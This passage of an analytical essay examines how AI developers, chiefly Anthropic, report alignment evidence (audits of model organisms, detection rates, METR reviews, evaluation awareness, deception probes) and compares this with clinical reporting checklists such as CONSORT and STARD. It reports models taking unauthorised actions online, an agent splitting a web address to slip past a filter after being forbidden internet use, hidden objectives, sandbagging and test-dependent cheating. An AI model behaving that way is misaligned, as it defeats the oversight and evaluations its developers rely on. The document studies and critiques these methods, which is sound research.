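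However, person-weeks measure effort rather than coverage, since three researchers could spend two weeks on one feature or on ten thousand. For the key findings, Anthropic refers readers to the model's system card, the document it publishes with each release. To judge a claim of absence, a reader would need to know how many features and situations the researchers examined, how they chose them, what they would have counted as a sign of a hidden goal, and which suspicious leads they dropped. The word "likely" also needs support, because Anthropic did not derive it from a measured detection rate for this kind of investigation.

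### Audits of models with known flaws

Anthropic cited earlier audits of model organisms as evidence that its assessment could catch a misaligned model. It introduced them as "three major exercises" but listed four.

In the 2025 hidden-objective exercise, researchers fine-tuned a Claude Haiku 3.5 model to be subtly misaligned. Human investigators, using some of the methods that Anthropic later applied to Opus 4.6, identified the concerning behaviour and traced its cause. This was the only exercise in which the researchers worked extensively to hide the flaw. They needed heavy-handed training to give the model its objective, and further adversarial training to stop it from readily confessing. Anthropic takes this difficulty as some evidence that small accidents in ordinary training are unlikely to produce a model with a coherent, hidden goal.

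The next exercise tested an automated auditor, an AI agent that looks for bad behaviour by putting a model through simulated scenarios. The targets were Claude Sonnet 3.5 models given written instructions to behave in a quirky way. The auditor identified the quirk in 7 of 10 cases without human help. One of the three quirks it missed was passive underperformance on research, which an auditor could mistake for ordinary weakness. Anthropic noted that this miss was relevant to its sabotage risks.

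Researchers then used realistic variants of Anthropic's own training process to make four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4. The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than their baseline models. A brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four, and concerning behaviour to a lesser degree in all four baselines. Anthropic attributed the baselines' behaviour to how it had trained them. A reviewer who flagged any concerning behaviour would have flagged all eight models, so the result depends on the reviewer's threshold.

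The last exercise used three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, though not to conceal it. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two benign models.

| Model organisms | Auditor | Detected | Lowest detection rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective | Human investigators | 1 of 1 | 5% |
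| Sonnet 3.5 with quirks | Automated auditor | 7 of 10 | 39% |
| Sonnet 4, subtly misaligned | Automated audit and brief manual review | 4 of 4 | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5, overt saboteurs | Human with an automated agent | 3 of 3 | 37% |

The last column gives one-sided 95% lower bounds, calculated as if the model organisms in each row were a random sample of models with that kind of flaw. This assumption is generous, because researchers chose and built the model organisms.

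These exercises test the whole audit process, not interpretability alone. The 7 of 10 result and the comparison with the four baselines both came from automated auditing of behaviour. None of the four results gives a detection rate for several person-weeks of examining a model's internals.

A developer could measure what interpretability adds by giving the same model organisms to two teams, one with interpretability tools and one without. The three quirky models that the automated auditor missed would be a good place to start. A model's internals might show whether it does poor research because it is incapable or because it is unwilling, which its behaviour alone may not show.

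The exercises also used weaker models than Opus 4.6. Anthropic expected its current methods to be substantially better than the earlier ones, but it had not fully repeated the exercises with its newest tools, or on model organisms built from its most capable models, which are the most likely to evade detection.

### Small samples and clean results

Three detections in three trials are compatible, at a one-sided 95% bound, with a true detection rate as low as about 37%. If an audit catches a fraction *p* of overt saboteurs, it will catch three in a row with probability *p*³, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.37.

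Even fewer tests measured false alarms. An auditor that wrongly flags 78% of benign models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing both models in a test of two. To show with 95% confidence that an auditor's detection rate is at least 90%, researchers would need 29 detections in a row.

Combining the four exercises into one detection rate (15 of 18 trials, with a lower bound of about 62%) would be misleading because the auditors, the methods and the kinds of flaw all differed. Testing the audit on a saboteur that nobody had trained to hide is also weak evidence of how often it would catch one that hides.

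The detection rate determines how much a clean result should reassure a reader. Let *d* be the share of misaligned models that the audit catches and *f* the share of sound models that it wrongly flags. If the probability of misalignment before the audit is *π*, the probability after a clean result is

*π*(1 − *d*) / [*π*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models, or 100 out of 1,000, are misaligned before the audit and that there are no false alarms. If the audit catches 70% of the misaligned models, 30 of them pass alongside the 900 sound ones, so a model with a clean result has a 30/930, or about 3%, chance of being misaligned. If the audit catches only 37%, 63 misaligned models pass and the chance is about 6.5%. A clean result therefore reduces the risk by about two thirds at the higher detection rate and about one third at the lower. The three audits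 of overt saboteurs cannot distinguish between these two rates.

False alarms also make a clean result less reassuring, because fewer sound models pass. With a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%, the probability that a model is unsound after a clean result is about 4.5%.

Anthropic's assessment of its interpretability work implies a different detection rate for each kind of misalignment, so a single statement that the model "passed" would hide how much the result lowers the probability of each kind. Suppose the 100 misaligned models consist of 50 with coherent goals, of which the investigation catches 70%, and 50 with context-dependent misalignment, of which it catches 10%. After a clean result, the probability of a coherent goal falls from 5% to 1.6%, while the probability of context-dependent misalignment falls only from 5% to 4.7%.

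### METR's reviews in spring 2026

In March, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, published a review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6. That risk report contained the same three claims about misaligned goals as the February risk report. METR used material that Anthropic had shared privately and public evidence, including its own measurements of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete.

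The reviewers chose "Uncertain" when rating their agreement with the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals. One reason was that synthetic honeypots, staged opportunities to misbehave, are less informative when a model can recognise them as artificial. Anthropic had used steering vectors to address this problem, but that did not remove the reviewers' doubt.

METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research and development, where Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, the reviewers wrote that they did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". This criticism of the argument does not imply that the risk is high. The same distinction applies to interpretability findings, because a model may have no hidden goals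 even if the evidence for this is weak.

METR published both its original review and an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. An appendix explained the differences, so readers can see which conclusions changed after discussion with the company.

METR had also reviewed the 2025 pilot, as had a team inside Anthropic. Both saw the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. The report's main team at Anthropic largely agreed with the two reviews but published the report with some disagreements unresolved.

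### Why the August 2026 rating rose

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them. Many of the other claims depend on this one. If a model can act covertly, the absence of visible misbehaviour is much weaker evidence that it is aligned.

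In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The rating was still "very low" in June, when Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, whose summary had mistakenly said "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) linked the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic gave the same explanation in a later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, saying that disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had increased its uncertainty.

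Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes those disclosures. On July 30 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had internet access because a third party had misconfigured the test environment. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that allowed it online. Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

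A fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light in August. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model the February report had focused on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the original search had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a further set in which the model also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

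Anthropic gave no such counts for the person-weeks of interpretability work. With them, a reader can see how much Anthropic searched, how it narrowed the search and how many cases it found. The reader can also see the main weakness, which is that both searches relied on AI to decide what deserved attention.

The higher rating therefore came from incidents in test logs, not from a finding about the models' internals. Anthropic thought its structured argument probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain of its overall picture. Barrett and colleagues separate the risk stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it, and this was a change in confidence. If Anthropic had stated its confidence separately in February, readers could have seen how far it fell.

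### Internal evidence in the August report

Anthropic's later analysis of the incidents shows why researchers may want evidence from a model's internals. In one case, Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it believed it was in a simulation. There was clear evidence that it was on the real internet, however, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Its written belief in a simulation therefore did not reliably predict how it would act when the situation was clearly real.

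In one example from the August report, described in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), researchers used internal evidence to check a model's stated reasons. They asked a Mythos 5 agent to extract data from a public web page but forbade it to use the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the agent described its next request as a harmless connection check. It split the web address into pieces, which got the request past the filter. Researchers decoded the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that expresses activations in words, and concluded that the agent was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction.

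Here the internal evidence agrees with the behaviour, which also suggests evasion because an innocent check would not require a disguised address. Ambiguous behaviour would be a harder test. To rely on the decoder in such a case, a reader would need to know how often its output indicates an intention to evade rules when the model has none, and whether the researchers interpreted the decoded text before or after seeing the agent's actions.

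The August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. One of its supporting claims is that this awareness only partly undermines the alignment assessment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objected that awareness could undermine the assessment considerably, and that the effect would be much greater if the model were dangerously misaligned. He also found the NLA evidence somewhat reassuring.

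His objection affects which detection rate to use when calculating how much evidence a clean result provides. A well-meaning model might behave much the same in tests and in real use, so measurements on ordinary models could suggest that awareness of being tested has little effect. But a model with a dangerous goal has a strong reason to behave well when it recognises a test. The calculation therefore needs the rate at which the audit catches models of that kind, which an average over ordinary models will overstate.

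Anthropic plans to give interpretability a larger role. thezvi quotes a list of measures that the company plans to complete by the time automating AI research has doubled the pace of progress. These include alignment assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate interpretability, and adversarial exercises to test its auditing methods. Without a definition of "meaningfully", a reader could not tell whether another few person-weeks of investigation would satisfy the plan.

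METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's feedback. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews, following Anthropic's announcement about independent evaluators.

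### Evaluation awareness in newer system cards

Anthropic has kept using interpretability to study evaluation awareness in its newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports that the model behaved slightly worse when researchers used steering to inhibit its internal representation of being in a test. They later repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same three vectors, and deception increased more than it had in earlier models.

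Repeating a method makes models easier to compare, but a larger increase could mean either that Opus 4.7 relied more heavily on recognising tests or that these vectors suppressed awareness more effectively in that model. To tell which, researchers would have to report how far awareness fell in each model as well as how behaviour changed.

Small differences in wording can also change what evidence is said to cover. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its adversarial testing had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. It recorded the correction in a public changelog, where anyone who had relied on the original wording could see it.

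The November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 quantifies evaluation awareness. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

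These figures come from a LessWrong forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema welcomes Anthropic's efforts to measure awareness but criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of its effect. The card reports that awareness influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts, but not whether the choice was better or worse than it would otherwise have been, or by how much.

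A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias an audit in either direction. The model might behave better because it expects someone to read the transcript, and the audit would then understate the danger. It might also attack a system only because it believes the system is simulated, which would lead the audit to overstate the danger.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the effect in a small experiment, putting models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

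Combining the two sets of figures shows what cheema wants Anthropic to report. If a model recognises 43% of its tests, cheats in 7% of those and cheats in 34% of the rest, the developer would measure a cheating rate of about 22%. In real use, where the model does not believe it is in a test, the rate would be 34%. The real gap could be smaller, because an explicit announcement probably affects a model more than its own suspicion does. A developer could estimate the gap by reporting cheating rates separately for transcripts with high and low awareness scores.

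## Clinical reporting checklists and what they changed

Anthropic's risk reports sometimes omit a number that readers need, such as how many features the researchers examined. Clinical trial reports had the same problem in the early 1990s, and medical researchers responded with a checklist.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance so that the groups they compare are alike on average. A doctor who can see the next assignment while enrolling patients might save the new drug for healthier people, which would make the groups differ. Trial teams prevent this with allocation concealment, for example by having a central computer reveal each assignment only after the patient has joined. A reader who learns only that a trial was "randomised" cannot tell whether the team took this precaution.

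The CONSORT checklist (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) grew out of two initiatives in 1994. An international group of trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors published the first version in 1996. That year, the statistician Douglas Altman wrote that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done". Revisions followed in 2001 and 2010, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent.

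Medical researchers followed CONSORT with guidelines for other kinds of study, including STROBE for observational studies, PRISMA for systematic reviews and STARD for diagnostic tests. The EQUATOR Network, founded in 2006, promotes these guidelines alongside CONSORT.

### What authors must report

The 2025 version of CONSORT has a 30-item checklist and a diagram that tracks participants through the trial. To revise it, the CONSORT group surveyed 317 people in three rounds, then discussed the results with 30 experts over two days. The group added seven items, revised three and deleted one. Hopewell and colleagues stress that the checklist does not tell researchers how to run a trial and that nobody should use it to score a trial's quality. The report of a badly run trial can satisfy every item, which lets readers see what went wrong.

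*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) reports a small trial of whether an expert could improve manuscripts submitted to *BMJ Open*. The expert checked half of the manuscripts against eight core CONSORT items and sent their authors specific requests. The other half went through the usual peer review.

Before a trial begins, researchers choose a primary outcome, the main result they will use to judge the treatment. CONSORT 2025 requires them to report what they measured, how they expressed it, how they combined it across participants, and when they measured it. For a blood pressure drug, the primary outcome might be the average change in systolic pressure after 12 weeks. For their trial, Blanco and colleagues chose the average number of core items, out of eight, that authors reported adequately in their first revised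 manuscript.

Authors must also account for everyone who entered the trial. The flow diagram gives the number of participants at each stage, with reasons for every loss. Blanco and colleagues screened 62 manuscripts and excluded 38, because the journal had rejected 34 without peer review and the authors of four had not supplied a checklist. The remaining 24 went through the trial as follows:

| Stage | Expert check | Usual review |
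|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned | 12 | 12 |
| Rejected after peer review | 3 | 3 |
| Revised by their authors | 9 | 9 |
| Included in the main analysis | 12 | 12 |

The last two rows differ because the researchers filled in scores for the six rejected manuscripts. They gave each one eight minus its original score because they considered rejecting a poorly reported trial an editorial success. A quarter of the scores in the main analysis are therefore assumptions, which readers could not tell from the averages alone.

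For harms, authors must report every unintended effect in each group and how they looked for them. A team that questions every patient will usually find more side effects than one that waits for complaints. Blanco and colleagues checked whether the expert's requests led to more rejections or slower revisions.

Researchers may depart from their plan, but they must report important changes and explain them. Blanco and colleagues listed four such changes, including a new statistical method and an adjustment for how complete each manuscript was at the start. The 2025 checklist also has a new section on open science, in which authors state where readers can find the protocol, analysis plan, data and code. A team could satisfy the data item by stating that it has not released any data.

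### The effect on reporting

The broadest evidence comes from a Cochrane systematic review, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012), which combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Its main comparison was between journals that endorsed CONSORT and journals that did not. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 outcomes, most of which were individual checklist items.

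Only five of those differences were statistically significant at the 1% level the reviewers used. Chance alone would produce about 0.3 such results among 27, so it is unlikely to explain all five. The largest effect was for allocation concealment, which trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). If 30% of trials in other journals described it adequately, about 54% in endorsing journals would. Endorsement made no difference to how well trials described the treatment.

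None of the evaluations was a randomised trial. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors or attract more careful authors, and reporting may have been improving anyway. Three of the five reviewers disclosed that they also led the CONSORT group.

A much larger audit is consistent with slow improvement. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, used a language model to check 21,041 trial articles. On average, articles from before 1990 reported 27% of the CONSORT items, and those published since 2010 reported 57%. The average was already 34% in the 1990s, though CONSORT existed for only part of that decade. Across all years, only 16% of articles described allocation concealment and 2% gave the location of the protocol.

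The audit had to leave out four items, including changes to the outcomes after a trial began. When an article mentioned no changes, the model tended to mark the item as unreported, although there might have been nothing to report. A human reader would face the same ambiguity, which authors can remove by writing "none".

### Outcome switching

A trial team switches outcomes when it publishes different outcomes from the ones it planned. It might drop the primary outcome, promote a secondary one, or change when it measures an outcome. Readers need to know about a switch because a team with many outcomes can usually find a favourable one. Suppose a trial of a useless treatment measures 14 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure.

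In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) looked for outcome switching in five leading journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT. They compared every trial the journals published over six weeks in 2015 with its protocol or public registry entry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial's authors had declared the change, but 58 of the 67 trials still needed a correction. The trials' authors reported 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of more than five per trial.

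The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials:

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 0 of 20 |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on primary outcomes, but reported fewer than half of the secondary outcomes correctly. Its editors told the team that they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report. *Annals* suggested that switching was acceptable if it did not affect the main results. Both positions conflict with CONSORT, which lets authors change an outcome but requires them to disclose it.

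Outcome switching is common well beyond these journals. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 89 articles and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and 50% to 75% in a secondary one. Many of the articles did not record whether researchers had disclosed the change, so these figures include some disclosed changes. Discrepancies are also not always attempts to improve a result. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology and found a major discrepancy in 76, most often in the time of measurement.

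Researchers could count these changes only because the trial teams had put dated plans in public registries. Without a registered plan, readers usually cannot detect such changes.

### Spin

An article can report every outcome correctly and still mislead readers about what the outcomes mean. Medical researchers call this spin. When a trial shows no statistically significant difference in the primary outcome, authors may emphasise a secondary outcome that did improve, or recommend the treatment anyway.

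In *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017) reviewed 35 reports on the practice. In the five that measured spin in the abstracts of randomised trials with null results, the share of abstracts containing it ranged from 40% to 68%, with a median of 60.5%. Many clinicians read only the abstract. Among 43 wound-care trials that did not clearly name a primary outcome, 32 reported at least one non-significant result in the main text, but only 12 did so in the abstract.

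More recent counts are similar. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 53 of 93 abstracts, and Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology*, found it in 35 of 66. Judging spin is partly subjective, and research teams define it differently, so differences between specialties may not mean much.

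Several reports reviewed by Chiu and colleagues found that authors most often spun a null result by claiming that two treatments worked equally well, in trials designed to show that one was better. A small trial can miss a real difference, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the treatments are equal. Developers could make the same mistake when an interpretability search finds no sign of deception, if they don't know how often the search would catch a deceptive model.

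CONSORT includes an item on interpreting results consistently with the data, but checking it takes judgement. It is much easier for an editor to verify that an article includes a confidence interval than to decide whether "encouraging" is a fair description of the result.

### Endorsement without enforcement

A journal can endorse CONSORT just by mentioning it in its instructions to authors. *Editors’ implementation of CONSORT guidelines* (2013), a note from the European Association of Science Editors, summarises a study of five leading medical journals after the CONSORT group issued guidelines for abstracts. Reporting improved where editors had a specific policy for applying the guidelines, but publicity alone generally had no effect.

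Requiring authors to submit a completed checklist is a stronger measure, but the completed form can be inaccurate. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues compared the checklists for 12 published trials with the articles themselves (*Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported...*, 2018). Six trials needed a specialised version of the checklist, and none of their authors had used it. Of the other six, only one article fully matched its checklist on the six items examined. The researchers suggest that a completed form may falsely reassure editors and reviewers. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about the "paper safety" of the Nimrod aircraft.

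Researchers have also tested ways to improve compliance in randomised trials. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) tested emailing peer reviewers a list of the ten most important and poorly reported items. Published trials then reported 69.3% of those items adequately, compared with 66.6% without the email, a difference that chance could easily explain. A parallel experiment with trial protocols found 46.1% with the email and 45.6% without it. *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates...* (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2025) found no reliable evidence that writing templates with the guidance built in improve reporting.

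The expert check in the *BMJ Open* trial improved reporting. Manuscripts that received the check reported an average of 7.0 of the eight core items adequately, compared with 5.7 after the usual review. Adjusted for the manuscripts' original scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Each check took the expert about 87 minutes. The trial was small and one person made all the checks, but the result suggests that a knowledgeable reader who makes specific requests improves reporting more than a reminder or a form does.

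A strict written policy may not be enough either. Cisneros-Barrios, Hernández-Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *EQUATOR reporting guideline use and editorial enforcement in four medical specialties*, graded the policies of 20 journals and found no significant correlation between strictness and how often authors reported using a guideline. Of the three strictest journals, *JAMA Ophthalmology* had by far the highest reported use of all 20, but the other two had rates of only 17% and 7%. However, the researchers read the policies in 2025, while the articles from 15 of the journals dated from 2019. They also graded what the policies required, which may differ from what editors checked.

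### Comparing a checklist with a safety case

CONSORT covers how researchers ran one study and what they found, while a safety case explains how evidence from many sources supports a decision about a system.

| Element | Trial report under CONSORT | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One trial | One system in a stated use |
| Starting point | A primary outcome, chosen in advance | A safety objective, such as a limit on annual risk |
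| Evidence | Every participant, planned outcome and harm | Results from many studies, often in summary |
| Reasoning | A short discussion of the results | An explicit argument from the evidence to the main claim |
| Doubts | Limitations and changes to the plan | Defeaters and residual risks |
| Decision | Outside the report | Whether to deploy, restrict or withdraw the system |
| After publication | The report usually stays as it is | The developer revises the case as the system changes |
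| Reviewer | Journal editors and peer reviewers | Internal reviewers, auditors or a regulator |

A safety case could follow the usual structure and still give an interpretability study a single line. Suppose the developer reports in that line that a monitor caught 13 of 14 model organisms, or 93%. A flow diagram might show that the team had built 20 and excluded six. The detection rate across all 20 would be 65% if the monitor missed all six excluded organisms, and 95% if it caught them all. The reasons for the exclusions would help a reader decide which figure is closer to the truth. Anthropic's counts from its search for cybersecurity incidents came close to such a diagram.

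The other CONSORT items would help in similar ways. If the team had chosen its alarm threshold before the test, readers would know it had not picked the one that gave the best score. A harms item would cover the method's side effects. For example, a steering vector that makes a model less aware of being tested might also make it less competent. A section on data and code would let an auditor repeat the analysis.

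Even a complete study report would not show whether a 93% detection rate is good enough. The developer would still have to argue in the safety case that the result applies to the deployed model and that the remaining risk is acceptable. In medicine, other people do much of this work. Systematic reviewers combine trials, panels grade the evidence with systems such as GRADE, and regulators decide whether to license a drug. An AI developer may do all of this itself, in one document about its own product.

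Safety cases also handle doubts more precisely than trial reports do, because each defeater applies to a particular step of the argument. A trial report can list "small sample" as a limitation without identifying which conclusion it weakens.

A developer could combine the two by attaching a full study report to each piece of evidence in the safety case. This would also help expose spin, because a reviewer could compare the claim in the argument with the result in the report. An executive who reads only the top-level claim could be misled by spin, much like a doctor who reads only a paper's abstract.

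CONSORT's record suggests that developers would not follow such a standard closely unless someone checked. A journal editor can refuse to publish an incomplete article, but a developer that publishes its own risk report has no editor. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August report, Anthropic could veto the review. An outside reviewer would have more influence if it had the right to request missing items and publish a list of those the developer did not supply. The evidence for checklists is still better than the evidence for safety cases, for which Sujan and colleagues found no empirical support.

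### Where the analogy is weak

Trial researchers need random assignment because they cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. Interpretability researchers can run the same prompt with and without a feature ablated, which gives them a cleaner comparison for that prompt than any doctor could get for a patient. However, the experiment does not show what would happen on other prompts, and ablation may disturb more than the feature of interest.

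Patients in a trial are also mostly independent of one another, so each adds about the same amount of information. Prompts often are not. Suppose a team tests a probe on 1,000 prompts, made by filling in 20 templates 50 times each. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is

1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 39.

A confidence interval that treats 1,000 prompts as independent would be about five times too narrow. Medical researchers have the same problem when they randomise whole hospitals or schools, and CONSORT has an extension for those trials.

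An interpretability team may use many prompts but study only one model. A trial with 1,000 patients gives some basis for predicting how the next patient will respond, but testing one model on 1,000 prompts gives little basis for predicting how its successor will behave. The closest medical equivalent is the n-of-1 trial, in which one patient alternates between treatments. CONSORT has an extension for that design too, but a doctor normally uses the result to treat the same patient.

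Doctors have outcomes whose meaning everyone accepts, such as death or a heart attack. Interpretability researchers have no such agreement about when a model is "deceptive" or "aware of being tested", and their answer may depend on the probe, its training examples and the threshold they chose. A feature's activation is more like a surrogate outcome, such as cholesterol measured in place of heart attacks. Just as a drug can improve a surrogate without helping patients, training could reduce the activity of a deception feature without reducing deception.

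Planning in advance is also harder in interpretability, because researchers often have to explore a model before they know which feature or component to test. CONSORT allows for exploratory trials and requires authors to separate planned analyses from later ones. An interpretability team could do the same by exploring one set of prompts and model organisms, writing down its hypothesis and threshold, and then testing them on another set.

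Registering the plan would offer less protection than it does in medicine. A trial team that registers before enrolling patients cannot know the results, because it still has to treat them and wait. A team with access to a model might run an experiment in an afternoon, see the result, and then register the experiment as a plan. To rule this out, a second team could build the test models after registration and keep them from the first team until the test.

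## A deception probe reported like a diagnostic test

A deception probe sorts a model's responses into those that look deceptive and those that do not, so it is more like a medical test than a treatment. The closest medical checklist is therefore STARD, not CONSORT. STARD can be usefully applied to *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Several teams have since rebuilt the paper's probe and tried it on other data.

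### How the probe works

The training data are simple factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers insert each statement as the model's own reply, once after telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They record the activations at one layer and train a simple classifier on them to tell which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each statement so that the probe learns from the intention to deceive and not from whether the statement turns out to be true.

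To score a new response, researchers average the probe's output over the response's tokens and flag the response if the average exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of answers to the ordinary requests in a public dataset called Alpaca.

According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random deceptive response a higher score than a random honest one, so guessing would achieve 0.5. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports its main result as at least 96% of deceptive responses detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

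### What STARD asks for

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a medical test should report. In its terms, the target condition is the disease, and the reference standard is the best available method of establishing whether a patient has it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, and the false positive rate is the share of them it flags. A test's sensitivity and specificity change with the patients and the setting.

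STARD-AI, an extension for AI, appeared in September 2025. To develop it, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues consulted more than 240 people and added or modified 18 items (*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, 2025). According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers should report the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, who labelled the data, whether the data resemble the population the test will be used on, and whether others can obtain the data and code.

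Like CONSORT, STARD has had a modest effect. After the original 2003 version, studies reported an average of 1.4 more items. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of emergency ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items.

One item is a description of the test detailed enough to replicate. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of tokens explained less than 1%. A probe report that gave the layer and the training facts but left out the exact instructions would omit the most important detail.

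### When the threshold was fixed

STARD asks researchers to define the threshold, justify it and say whether they chose it in advance. Cooney and colleagues found that they could match Apollo's reported performance only by following the released code, which appeared to differ from the method in the paper. The paper sets the threshold at the score that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pools the tokens from all these responses and takes the score that 1% of tokens exceed, which readers could not have learned from the paper alone. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold, the detection rate on Apollo's role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The lower detection rate implies that the corrected threshold is higher, so the original presumably flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

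A correctly calculated threshold can still fail on new data. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained a similar probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They tested it on questions about hazardous subjects, where the model sometimes denied knowing an answer it had given elsewhere. The probe's AUROC was 0.936, as most of the lies scored higher than the honest answers in the same dataset. But it flagged none of the 139 lies, because they all scored below the threshold set on ordinary requests.

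Even the 0.936 is less impressive than it looks. Nearly all the lies were denials of knowledge, and most of the honest answers were not. Flagging every denial as a lie, without using any activations, would have given an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues also scored the responses along 1,000 random directions in the model's activations, and the best 2.5% of these directions had AUROCs of at least 0.926. Readers need such baselines to know how much the probe adds.

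### The two-by-two table

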